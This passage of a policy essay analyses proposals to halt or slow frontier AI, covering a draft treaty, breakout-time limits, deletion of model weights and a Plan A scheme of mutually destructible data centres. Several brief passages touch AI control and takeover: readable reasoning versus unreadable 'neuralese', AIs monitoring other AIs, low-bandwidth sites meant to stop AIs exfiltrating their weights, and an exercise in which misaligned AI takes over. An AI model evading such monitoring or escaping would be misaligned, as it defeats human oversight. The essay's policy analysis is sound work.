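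Under the draft, members would therefore ban or supervise research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and designing or making better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers and check where they worked, and inspectors would check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, a sign of forbidden research.

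The research ban would probably slow large teams, which need salaries, chips and staff who keep the work secret. It would do less to stop a few people from testing a new idea on ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues admit would be hard to detect. This gap is serious if such a group could make the next big advance. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks this is unlikely because they estimate that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. If so, removing chips would itself slow research a great deal, and a research ban would add less.

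Another participant in the same discussion doubts that a formal ban is needed. They expect that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research continues. With efficiency tripling every year, destroying 99% of the chips delays a group by only about four years, so the 15-to-30-year estimate makes sense only if research slows sharply when chips are scarce.

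At the other extreme, a commenter wants governments to make it a crime to share advances in machine learning without permission, and ideally to close the AI labs and forbid new ones. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but warned that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. A commenter raised a different objection, asking what would happen if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence under such a regime. With Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones, the two governments best able to exploit the method would both learn it and could use it in secret, while the restrictions kept it from everyone else.

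### If the agreement breaks down

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for a long shutdown of frontier AI development by international agreement. The project instead recommends Plan A, under which AI continues to improve slowly, though one of its authors called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A".

The main objection to Plan S is that it wouldn't last. One Plan A author estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. Another concludes that this makes a complete shutdown worse than Plan A, because countries would go back to racing having gained little from the delay.

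If the risk of an agreement ending stayed constant, it would be about 7% a year. The agreement would then have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and an 18% chance of lasting 25, the minimum that some supporters of Plan S hope for. Plan A faces the same yearly risk but for a shorter time. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

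A 50% chance of the agreement breaking down within ten years is a reasonable guess given the history of arms control, though nobody can measure the chance for an agreement unlike any before it. The United States left the Iran deal after three years and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union, after 32 years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. A halt on AI might be harder to sustain than any of these, since countries would have to give up something with enormous commercial value.

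Dismantling the supply chain is meant to answer this objection. If the chips and fabs are gone when the agreement ends, countries have to restart the race from much further back. The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the added time. Suppose the agreement breaks down after ten years and a group then starts the ten-year task. From that point, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the group gets no new chips.

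| Chips left when the agreement ends | If methods stood still during the halt | If methods improved 20% a year during the halt |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 6.4 years | 4.7 years |

Destroying 99% of the chips would lengthen the restarted race by about four years in both cases, on top of the ten years the halt had already lasted. The gain would be larger if scarce chips also slowed research, and smaller if countries could rebuild their fabs within those four years. If methods had instead kept tripling in efficiency throughout the halt, anyone who could secretly assemble the surviving 1% of chips could have finished the task before the agreement broke down.

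So the reply is partly right. Destroying chips would make a breakdown less dangerous, provided that the limits on research had mostly held. It is less clear whether it would make a breakdown less likely. A country that left the MIRI agreement in bad faith could keep its data centres and start training at once, whereas a country without fabs would first have to rebuild them in view of its rivals, which might make leaving less tempting. But destroying most of the world's chips also makes any hidden ones more valuable. One of Plan A's authors pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic importance in a world full of data centres, but might have a great deal if those data centres had been dismantled. By 2040, with methods perhaps 10 to 100 times as efficient as in 2030, such a project could be a few years away from automating AI research. The same author still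 thought that dismantling the supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A.

How much a ten-year halt achieves depends on how people use the time, but the objection also assumes that it would achieve little. Alignment researchers could continue to study existing models, though not the more capable ones that Plan A would let them examine. Some supporters of Plan S would use the time to make people more intelligent, for instance through genetic technology, so that wiser generations could decide whether to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks a large increase in intelligence across the whole population is almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60. An agreement with a 7% risk of collapsing each year would have about a 13% chance of lasting 30 years. A halt that depends on human enhancement therefore seems unlikely to last long enough, while one intended to give alignment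 researchers an extra decade has roughly even odds of lasting that long.

In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a forum discussion, one participant objected that a deal against all AI progress couldn't last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choice again when it ended. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it has less force against the MIRI draft, whose restrictions governments could lift once they judged that the danger had passed. Even the co-author who prefers Plan A thinks a crude slowdown would be better than none. They give a 20% chance of a great future with no slowdown, 50% if governments enforced harsh limits on compute for ten years, and 95% if governments carried out Plan A well.

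### How far governments have gone

No government had agreed to a halt of this kind by December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI, and that the political will for their proposed agreement didn't exist. A participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought recent political momentum pointed more towards Plan S than Plan A.

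Governments have taken narrower steps that an agreement could build on. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. The United States also limits exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to dozens of countries. Those controls give officials practice in tracking chips, but they leave American companies free to build more data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States, but even a moratorium would leave existing chips running and chip factories open.

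Supporters of a halt disagree about whether to pursue such partial measures. Scher and colleagues describe a path that starts with a joint US-Chinese declaration and research on verification, moves on to advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller first steps that leave AI research running, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. A gradual approach also gives AI companies time to train stronger models and install more chips, both of which would shorten the breakout time under a later agreement.

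## The case for capping models and chips to hold a set breakout time

The MIRI draft limits how much computing people may do, and the breakout time depends on that limit. A September 2026 LessWrong post, the source of the earlier example about GPT-6 and Fable 5.0, proposes that governments instead choose a breakout time first, then set limits on models and chips to achieve it. A skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted models would need at least that long to build dangerous AI.

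The post's author prefers holding a set breakout time to freezing AI at today's level, banning models above some level of danger, or capping chips and training runs at a fixed size. They object to a danger threshold because a model can be harmless and still put a cheater close to building a dangerous one. Today's models already help researchers build their successors, so the author expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%. The later step is also shorter in Gan's takeoff model. A ban set just below the danger level would therefore give inspectors very little time to catch anyone who broke it.

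### The target and the limits

The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years, measured until AI can either improve itself with no human help or help someone carry out a biological attack, for instance with a new virus. Both would probably come before superintelligence, though self-improving AI might need only months more to get there. The limits have to be set for whichever of the two would come first. Chip limits protect less against biological attacks, because once a model can help with one, an attacker needs only enough chips to run it.

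The target includes a margin for error because the author thinks AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment and wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year. They would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. They admit the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but defend it by arguing that institutions are slow and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year.

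Governments could reach the target by limiting models, chips or both. In the GPT-6 example, falling back to Fable 5.0 would let them permit twice as many chips. For a rough comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress, or half to one model generation (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). At that rate, twice the compute is worth about four to seven months, and giving up a generation of models would let governments permit 10 to 100 times as many chips. The estimate describes a race between countries and may not carry over to a breakout. If it does, governments that want to keep their chips running should give up their strongest models first.

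The limits would tighten if more efficient algorithms or models above the limit became public. The pause would ban research on more efficient algorithms, but the author expects some of it to continue in secret and eventually become public. Suppose the strongest permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone publishes a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority in charge of the pause should then consider deleting Model 8 and permitting nothing stronger than Model 7. If someone released a model above the limit for anyone to download, the authority would instead reduce the number of chips any one organisation may hold.

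Under the simple formula T = E/R, a 17% cut in chips would also offset a 20% gain in efficiency. Offsetting an advance as large as the transformer would require an 86% cut.

### Time to detect, decide and respond

The target rests on a simple condition:

breakout time > time to detect cheating + time to decide + time to respond

Suppose inspectors take six months to discover a secret project, and governments then take three months to agree on the evidence and a response, and three more to shut the project down. The true breakout time then has to exceed 12 months. If the official estimate might be two or three times the true figure, governments should aim for an estimated breakout time of two or three years, respectively.

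| Illustrative case | Detect | Decide | Respond | Total | Target, if the estimate may be three times too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Inspectors inside labs | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| Governments need a new law | 6 months | 8 months | 3 months | 17 months | 51 months |

Inspectors could shorten the first step by working alongside staff in labs and data centres, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes. They would question employees and examine the hardware, which would make it extremely difficult to train a model there unnoticed. They would be less useful against a project at an undeclared site.

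The eight-month figure for passing a new law comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Congress took about that long to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the reader considers this fast, because the public could see the damage and demanded action. Writing detailed rules and staffing an agency would take years more. A pause agreement would therefore need to set the penalties in advance, so that governments would only have to judge the evidence. The LessWrong author thinks the penalties must include attacks on the worst violators' data centres, but doesn't go into detail.

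The author believes AI is one to two years from full self-improvement at the current rate. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 if nobody slows development. If either is right, freezing AI at today's frontier without cutting chips would probably leave a breakout time shorter than the target. If a freeze left a breakout time of one year, the share of its chips that a group could keep would depend on how much research slows when chips are scarce. The estimates of this in the section on chips and algorithms differ widely.

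| How research speed depends on chips | Chips kept, for two years | Chips kept, for three years |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 50% | 33% |
| AI Futures Project's estimate, run backwards | 37% | 21% |
| Gan's square-root rule | 25% | 11% |
| Interviewed researchers' guess, extended | 4% | 0.7% |

Faster detection would let people keep more chips. In the example, inspectors inside the labs reduce the target breakout time from three years to two. Under Gan's rule, everyone could then keep a quarter of their chips instead of a ninth.

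The cap in the post applies to each organisation, so a government could take over ten companies that had each obeyed the limit. By Gan's rule, ten times the chips would shorten a three-year breakout time to about 11 months, or to less than four if the true breakout time were one year rather than three. Other countries would notice the takeover at once, but in the example they would need six months to decide and respond. The cap would therefore have to cover all the chips in a country as well as those of each company.

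### Deleting the strongest models

The author's gut instinct is that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. They don't think GPT-6 can fully automate its own improvement, but they expect it to speed up research toward full automation. They think a pause that permitted GPT-6 could still work, but with less room for error.

Deleting the weights would also set back companies that never had them. Many of these companies rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese companies have depended on it heavily, according to the author. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would have a similar effect, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. But deletion can't undo the distillation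 that has already happened.

Removing only the best model would add little to breakout time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The delay was about four months because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. Deletion lasts longer than a waiting period, but it also leaves researchers with the next-best model, so governments would have to delete several models to cause a long delay.

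They could go back only as far as the best open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and too many people have copies for a government to delete them all. The author puts these models six to eight months behind the best closed ones. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) finds a gap of about six months between American and Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was released in October 2026, and an American model had first exceeded its score on Epoch AI's capability index that April.

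If the frontier is one to two years from full self-improvement and the best open-weight models are another six to eight months behind, deleting every closed model would leave a breakout time of at most 18 to 32 months. It would probably be shorter, since labs would still know how they made the deleted models. On these figures, deletion alone reaches the two-year minimum only if the more optimistic estimate of today's position is right. The author proposes cutting chips as well, and cutting them further whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

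Inspectors would also have to confirm that the weights were gone, but a company could keep a copy on a few storage drives. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping data centres' memory every few minutes, which would destroy any saved versions of a model that operators were secretly training. It also proposes recomputing a sample of the outputs to catch hidden work. Nobody had demonstrated these checks to the standards it sets. Even if the checks worked, they would cover only the inspected data centres and would not find a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

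A company that secretly kept a copy of a deleted model could start its breakout from that model. If inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy, they should calculate the breakout time of that company, and of its government, as though they still had the model. Deletion would still hold back everyone without a copy, and chip limits would restrict what a cheater could do with one.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

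Nobody can measure an AI breakout time by attempting a breakout, because a successful attempt would produce the AI that the agreement is meant to prevent. Governments would have to rely on models of AI progress, whose results are uncertain even for small policies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Lifland calls these highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's four months for superintelligence is in the same range, but both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

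The post's margin for error would cover some mistakes. Suppose governments trusted Gan's rule and cut chips to 11% to lengthen breakout time from one year to three. If the interviewed researchers are right about how weakly research depends on chips, breakout would actually take about 20 months, which is still longer than the 12 months needed to stop a cheater. But if the starting breakout time were also six months instead of a year, the result would be ten months, and a cheater could reach superintelligence before being stopped.

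Forecasters who disagree about when AI will automate its own research would also disagree about how strict the limits should be. Someone who thinks this is ten years away would see no reason to delete anything today, while someone who expects it next year would want deep cuts now. Jurkovic wants outside experts to measure AI progress, how much of AI research is automated, and what labs use their compute for. These measurements would narrow the disagreement and could show an authority that breakout time was falling. Jurkovic is willing to adjust the limits, but this helps only if the authority learns of the fall in time, which it would not if a lab kept secret a method that shortened breakout time.

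### Getting governments to agree

Even one fixed number can be hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number separated the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests. That number was how many inspections each side would allow on its territory in a year, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. Under the breakout rule, governments would have to agree on an estimate that nobody can check and then accept new limits each time the estimate changed.

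The limits would mostly become stricter, because leaked methods don't become secret again. If each leak lowered the permitted level by one model, as in the author's example, three leaks would lower it from Model 8 to Model 5, the best open-weight model in that example. After that, the authority could cut only chips. The author describes the threshold as a starting point that the authority can change, but doesn't say who would control the authority or how it would overrule a country that objected. Governments could agree in advance how many chips to give up for each gain in efficiency. They would then argue about the size of each gain, and a country that had invested heavily in data centres would have a reason to call it small.

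A common breakout target would also demand more of whichever country was ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States has ten times as much compute as China. The strongest models are also American, so the United States would have to give up more compute and more model capability to reach the same breakout time. This might make the rule easier for China to accept. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. But an American government would have to give up much of its lead based on a disputed estimate.

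The two governments' existing dialogue on AI may not be the place to negotiate the breakout rule. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to produce some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The breakout rule would require an arms control negotiation, with limits on both countries' models and chips.

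## The case for building more chips that rivals can destroy

Under the breakout rule, governments would have to take chips out of use whenever algorithms improved. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would do nearly the opposite, holding back software improvements but letting the world's AI compute grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. Each country could destroy the other's new chips if the deal failed, so that the extra chips wouldn't make a later race more dangerous.

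In the scenario, inspectors from both countries monitor nearly all AI chips from about 2030. Companies keep training and selling models up to a capability ceiling, and according to *Introducing Plan A* both governments raise that ceiling at the same time and rate. During the five-year pause starting in 2035, they put millions or even billions of expert-level AIs to work on alignment and other problems.

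### Why more chips rather than better software

A government can count chips, guard them and, if it has to, blow them up. It has much less control over an algorithm, which a researcher can memorise and take to another country.

Plan A estimates that if companies published all their research, covert projects could use about two-thirds of the progress that comes from algorithms and data. They could use only about a tenth of the progress from larger training runs, because they would have to steal the trained models to benefit from it. If each source supplied half of all progress, covert projects would get 38% of the total. If all progress came from algorithms and data, they would get 67%. These estimates are rough, but the difference between two-thirds and a tenth is large enough that the argument would still hold if they were off by a good deal.

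Progress in software is also hard to reverse. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that nobody can really uninvent an algorithm. If a new method proved dangerous, everyone who had learned it would still know it. He also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, which may break the techniques used to align and control AI. A larger version of a familiar design seems only slightly riskier to him.

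Spare compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. Today's models usually reason in words, in a "chain of thought" that people and other AIs can check for signs of trouble. Future models might reason more efficiently in internal numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called "neuralese". If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute for the same result, companies could make up the difference in about 17 months with compute growing fivefold a year, as it does in the early part of the scenario. With a fixed number of chips, they would get a tenth as much done.

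The other main argument for building more chips is that capable AIs could do safety research themselves. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. One of his co-authors thinks the problem might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Over a five-year pause, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would do 500 years' worth of thinking. But the first of these AIs would have to help with alignment before anyone knew how to align them reliably. Under Plan A, developers would keep them in secured data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them.

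The AI Futures Project has also run about ten exercises in which players start from an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, these went much better on average than exercises that started with a race. In one that failed, the players limited compute severely without checking how anyone used it. Few people could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress. A few years later, a new US administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened roughly twice. The results depend heavily on what the players and organisers believe about AI, so the exercises are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how likely each failure is.

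### Holding back software

Slowing algorithmic progress while compute grows so fast would be difficult. Under Plan A, a consortium led by the United States and China would decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to use, and would try to make larger training runs the main source of improvement. Companies would have to publish their research. Competitors could then copy any advance, so a company would have less to gain from making one. But researchers often like publishing, so this rule may attract them to the work. One author found this objection compelling and agreed that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

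A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion doubts that regulators could manage it. The participant imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and is busy with complaints about other models. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the method may also make AIs more likely to scheme, and the US president has to persuade other leaders to give up a method their companies already use.

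The participant thinks regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. If efficiency normally triples each year, progress at half that speed would still make algorithms about 240 times as efficient after ten years. Better software would then shorten the breakout time, as would extra chips.

### The price in breakout time

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". The chips do useful work under supervision while the deal lasts, but if it fails, whoever controls them can use them to race to superintelligence.

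In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 through 2033, then by roughly 60% a year until 2040. The world has a little over 100 times as much compute by the start of 2033 as it had in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would then make it 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and a 10,000-fold increase roughly 600 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

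The result depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. The weaker rules from the section on chips and algorithms give longer times for the same one-year explosion:

| How research speed depends on compute | With 100 times the compute (2033) | With 10,000 times the compute (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Plan A's authors | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Gan's square-root rule | 5 weeks | 4 days |
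| Interviewed researchers' guess, extended | 4 months | 7 weeks |

The 14-hour figure is probably too short. It extrapolates a rough estimate over a 10,000-fold range, and Forethought itself has estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months. An intelligence explosion could finish in a day only if AIs could reach superintelligence by modifying existing models, without a full training run. In Kokotajlo's own, less extreme example, a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

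Even a breakout time of seven weeks would be far too short for the breakout rule, whose basic example allows 12 months to stop a cheater. Plan A accepts a very short breakout time and relies on a much faster response.

The problem is made worse by algorithms that companies would publish and the consortium would then forbid them to use, because a government that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. Plan A would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have the chips and knowledge to start a fast intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start first for fear that another would.

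How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast can't add much to the risk. But if scarce compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A's extra chips could cause a fast explosion and raise the risk a great deal.

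### Making the new chips easy to destroy

Plan A calls its remedy mutually assured compute destruction. Each side could destroy the AI chips that the other had added since the deal began. The AI Futures Project says in the scenario's opening summary that humanity enters this arrangement intentionally.

In one method, manufacturers would design new American chips to stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could then shut down the other country's chips without hurting anyone by no longer sending the message. But someone might fake the message or disable the check.

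The other method would be harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country's troops could seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the people inside would destroy the chips rather than let them be captured. China would not have to fire missiles at Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, where an attack could easily start a world war.

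The sites are close to the rival for the same reason. One author argues that if the data centres were further away, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might manage to defend them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

Kokotajlo would use both methods because each has different critics. Some critics said politicians would never trust a technical switch, and others said the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia. He isn't committed to those two countries and thinks others would volunteer in return for money, partial ownership of the data centres or a say in how AI develops. The hosts would also gain military leverage, since they too could destroy the chips on their territory.

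Mongolia would need far more electricity. One reader of Plan A, citing a chatbot, put the capacity of the country's grid at about two gigawatts, roughly twice what the reader believed a single recent training run had used. An author replied that AI on the scenario's scale would need new power stations wherever companies built the data centres, so they might as well build the stations in Mongolia.

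Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target data centres. Plan A deliberately makes data centres vulnerable, on the assumption that only the intended adversary will exploit this, and only for the intended reason. But a data centre that China can easily seize may also be an easier target for a terrorist group or a third country.

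Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage" that the other side would leave alone. The reserves would match what each country had before the deal, so if both sides destroyed everything else, they would return to roughly their earlier balance.

| Share of the world's AI compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use in 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |
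| In the reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% |

By 2040 the reserves would be about 0.01% of the world's chips, so the destruction would have to be extremely thorough. If the two sides destroyed 99% of the chips, the remaining 1% would still be 100 times the 2030 stock, enough to complete an intelligence explosion in an estimated two weeks. Switches on the chips might destroy them more reliably than soldiers could, if the switches worked on nearly every chip.

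Destroying all the new chips would not return breakout time to what it was in 2030. Governments and companies would probably still have copies of models as good as the best human experts, and they would know every algorithm published since then. The reserves would restore the earlier amount of hardware, but countries would begin racing again from a point much closer to superintelligence.

### Noticing a breach and striking in time

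If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to notice it might be too late. Davidson thinks a government that cheated would probably corrupt the monitoring equipment, start the explosion in secret and keep copying the improved weights and methods to a safe place. It would also prepare to defend its data centres and to destroy the other side's as soon as anyone noticed. Even if the other side then destroyed the cheating government's data centres, that government would have a large lead in the race to rebuild.

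The cheater could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work. But the people who maintain the monitoring would need AIs to look for the same weaknesses in order to fix them.

Kokotajlo proposes publishing logs of what happens in research data centres in real time. If government auditors visited once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits. Officials might also fail to recognise a dangerous experiment that a company had labelled as alignment research. Rival companies, foreign governments and outside scientists could all check public logs, and some of them would have a strong motive to find something wrong.

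Public logs would help only if they were complete. A participant in the online discussion notes that the transparency proposal concedes, in a footnote, that a cheater could hide research inside activity that looks innocent. Data centres that serve customers would also stay private. An AI doing research uses chips in the same way as one answering customers' questions, so a government could disguise a research workforce as paying customers. Kokotajlo hopes that engineers will develop tools to audit these data centres without exposing what the customers do.

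Inspectors would also have to become more accurate as the chip stock grew. The same participant quotes a target from Plan A of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. The unverified 0.1% would be small in 2030, but by 2040 it would be ten times all the compute that existed in 2030. A cheater might find it hard to bring all of that together in one project, but the target could still be far too loose by the end of the deal.

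Slow network connections could limit what a cheating government saved. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres with so little bandwidth that an AI would need decades to send out its own weights, and guards who search visitors for storage drives. These precautions are meant to stop AIs from escaping, but they would also hinder a cheating government, as long as the other side's inspectors could enforce them.

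After noticing a breach, the other side would still have to reach the data centres. Davidson imagines the cheater disabling the switches on its own chips, then disrupting its rival's military and flying in troops to protect the chips. He proposes that no country keep any military presence in the region around its data centres. That would delay a defence, but perhaps not for the days that a fast intelligence explosion would take.

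The arrangement also becomes harder to design when more than two powers can start an intelligence explosion. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the data centres it could not reach itself, and China and Europe might cheat together. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who can destroy what, and thinks it quite plausible that they would fail.

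### Whether a government would do it

Davidson is most concerned that governments would be able to destroy a cheater's chips but would decide against it. The United States doesn't attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would strike back. Fear of retaliation also works against Plan A. If the United States started an intelligence explosion, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

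China would have to choose between certain economic disaster and a danger its leaders might not fully believe in. Destroying the chips might not help it win the race that followed, because the United States would already be ahead and could have saved its new weights and algorithms. China's share of the remaining compute would also fall from 20% to 8%. The threat therefore depends on both governments staying convinced, through several changes of leadership, that an intelligence explosion would be intolerably dangerous. If they became unsure and debated for a few days, a fast explosion could finish before they decided.

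The United States would also have a reason to press the button itself, since its share would rise from 35% to 80%. The damage to its economy would be enormous, but a president who expected a war or a race anyway might accept it.

Each side would also have to destroy the other's fabs and robots, not just its data centres, because a country that kept its fabs could quickly make new chips, and one with billions of robots could quickly build new fabs. Plan A confines fabs and robots to special economic zones that the rival can reach, and by the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson thinks it unlikely that any government would go through with this, and points out that Nvidia has already lobbied the US government into removing export controls on its chips. Companies would fight far harder to save most of the economy.

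80,000 Hours put this objection to Kokotajlo, who agreed that the cost would be huge but said that it should be. If destroying chips were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants them to destroy chips only to prevent something they fear even more, such as a rival about to gain complete power over them.

In his example, a Chinese company develops AI that learns quickly on the job, in a way that defeats existing alignment techniques. The public logs would reveal this, and the United States would ask China to stop it. If China refused, the United States might impose tariffs or other penalties, and would destroy the chips only if it were frightened enough. On this view, the more a project frightens other countries, the less likely anyone is to carry it out.

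Kokotajlo also accepts that governments might back down if the danger were unclear. He describes a future president who favours AI and announces, after real progress in alignment, that American companies can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. He still considers this a massive improvement on the present course, because people would have had several more years to study alignment and examine the companies' arguments.

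This answer works better for an open breach than for a secret one. If a president announces the plan, other countries can debate it before the explosion starts, but if a government starts in secret, the debate uses up the time available to stop it. In both cases, if nobody destroys the chips, the explosion happens much faster than it would have without the deal. Kokotajlo's comparison with the present course therefore depends on whether the extra years of safety research reduce the danger more than the extra speed increases it. According to the interview, the people who wrote Plan A give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

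Davidson suggests that, as the chip stock grows, governments could prevent hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres whenever they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could destroy most of the world economy. Kokotajlo's answer also depends on governments weighing how frightening a particular breach is, whereas an automated system would require them to define in advance exactly which breaches justify destruction.

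One of Plan A's authors suggests the less drastic step of letting countries add to their reserves while the deal lasts. They could store the weights of safer but less efficient models, along with many special chips that have such a model built into the hardware and can't run any other. If these survived, people would lose less when governments destroyed the ordinary chips, so the threat to destroy those chips would be easier to believe. The special chips might still help a country race if their built-in models were good enough to do AI research.

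Davidson also worries that if a race began in 2040 and nobody destroyed any chips, China would have a much better chance of winning than it does today. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China before the deal, but by 2040 it would have less than twice as much, and China would know all the published algorithms. Davidson remains sympathetic to Plan A overall, but leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly.

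### Sabotage without an agreement

The idea of keeping AI in check by threatening to destroy it predates Plan A. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain dominance through AI. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* calls mutually assured compute destruction a version of MAIM. One of the three who proposed MAIM complained that Plan A didn't cite it, and the AI Futures Project called this an oversight and promised to add a footnote.

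*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that rivals could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks against a superintelligence project. Nobody would then build superintelligence, because everyone would expect the attempt to fail. Each country would also slow its own development, whereas in a race it tries to slow only its rivals.

MAIM needs no treaty, so countries that don't trust each other enough to sign one could still adopt it. But each government would decide for itself which projects were threatening enough to attack, perhaps using poor intelligence. Governments would have no agreed inspections to correct a mistake and no public logs to confirm that a suspicious data centre was harmless. MAIM also wouldn't limit algorithms or set up reserves. As chips and software improved, the breakout time would shrink, leaving rivals less time to find and sabotage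 a project.

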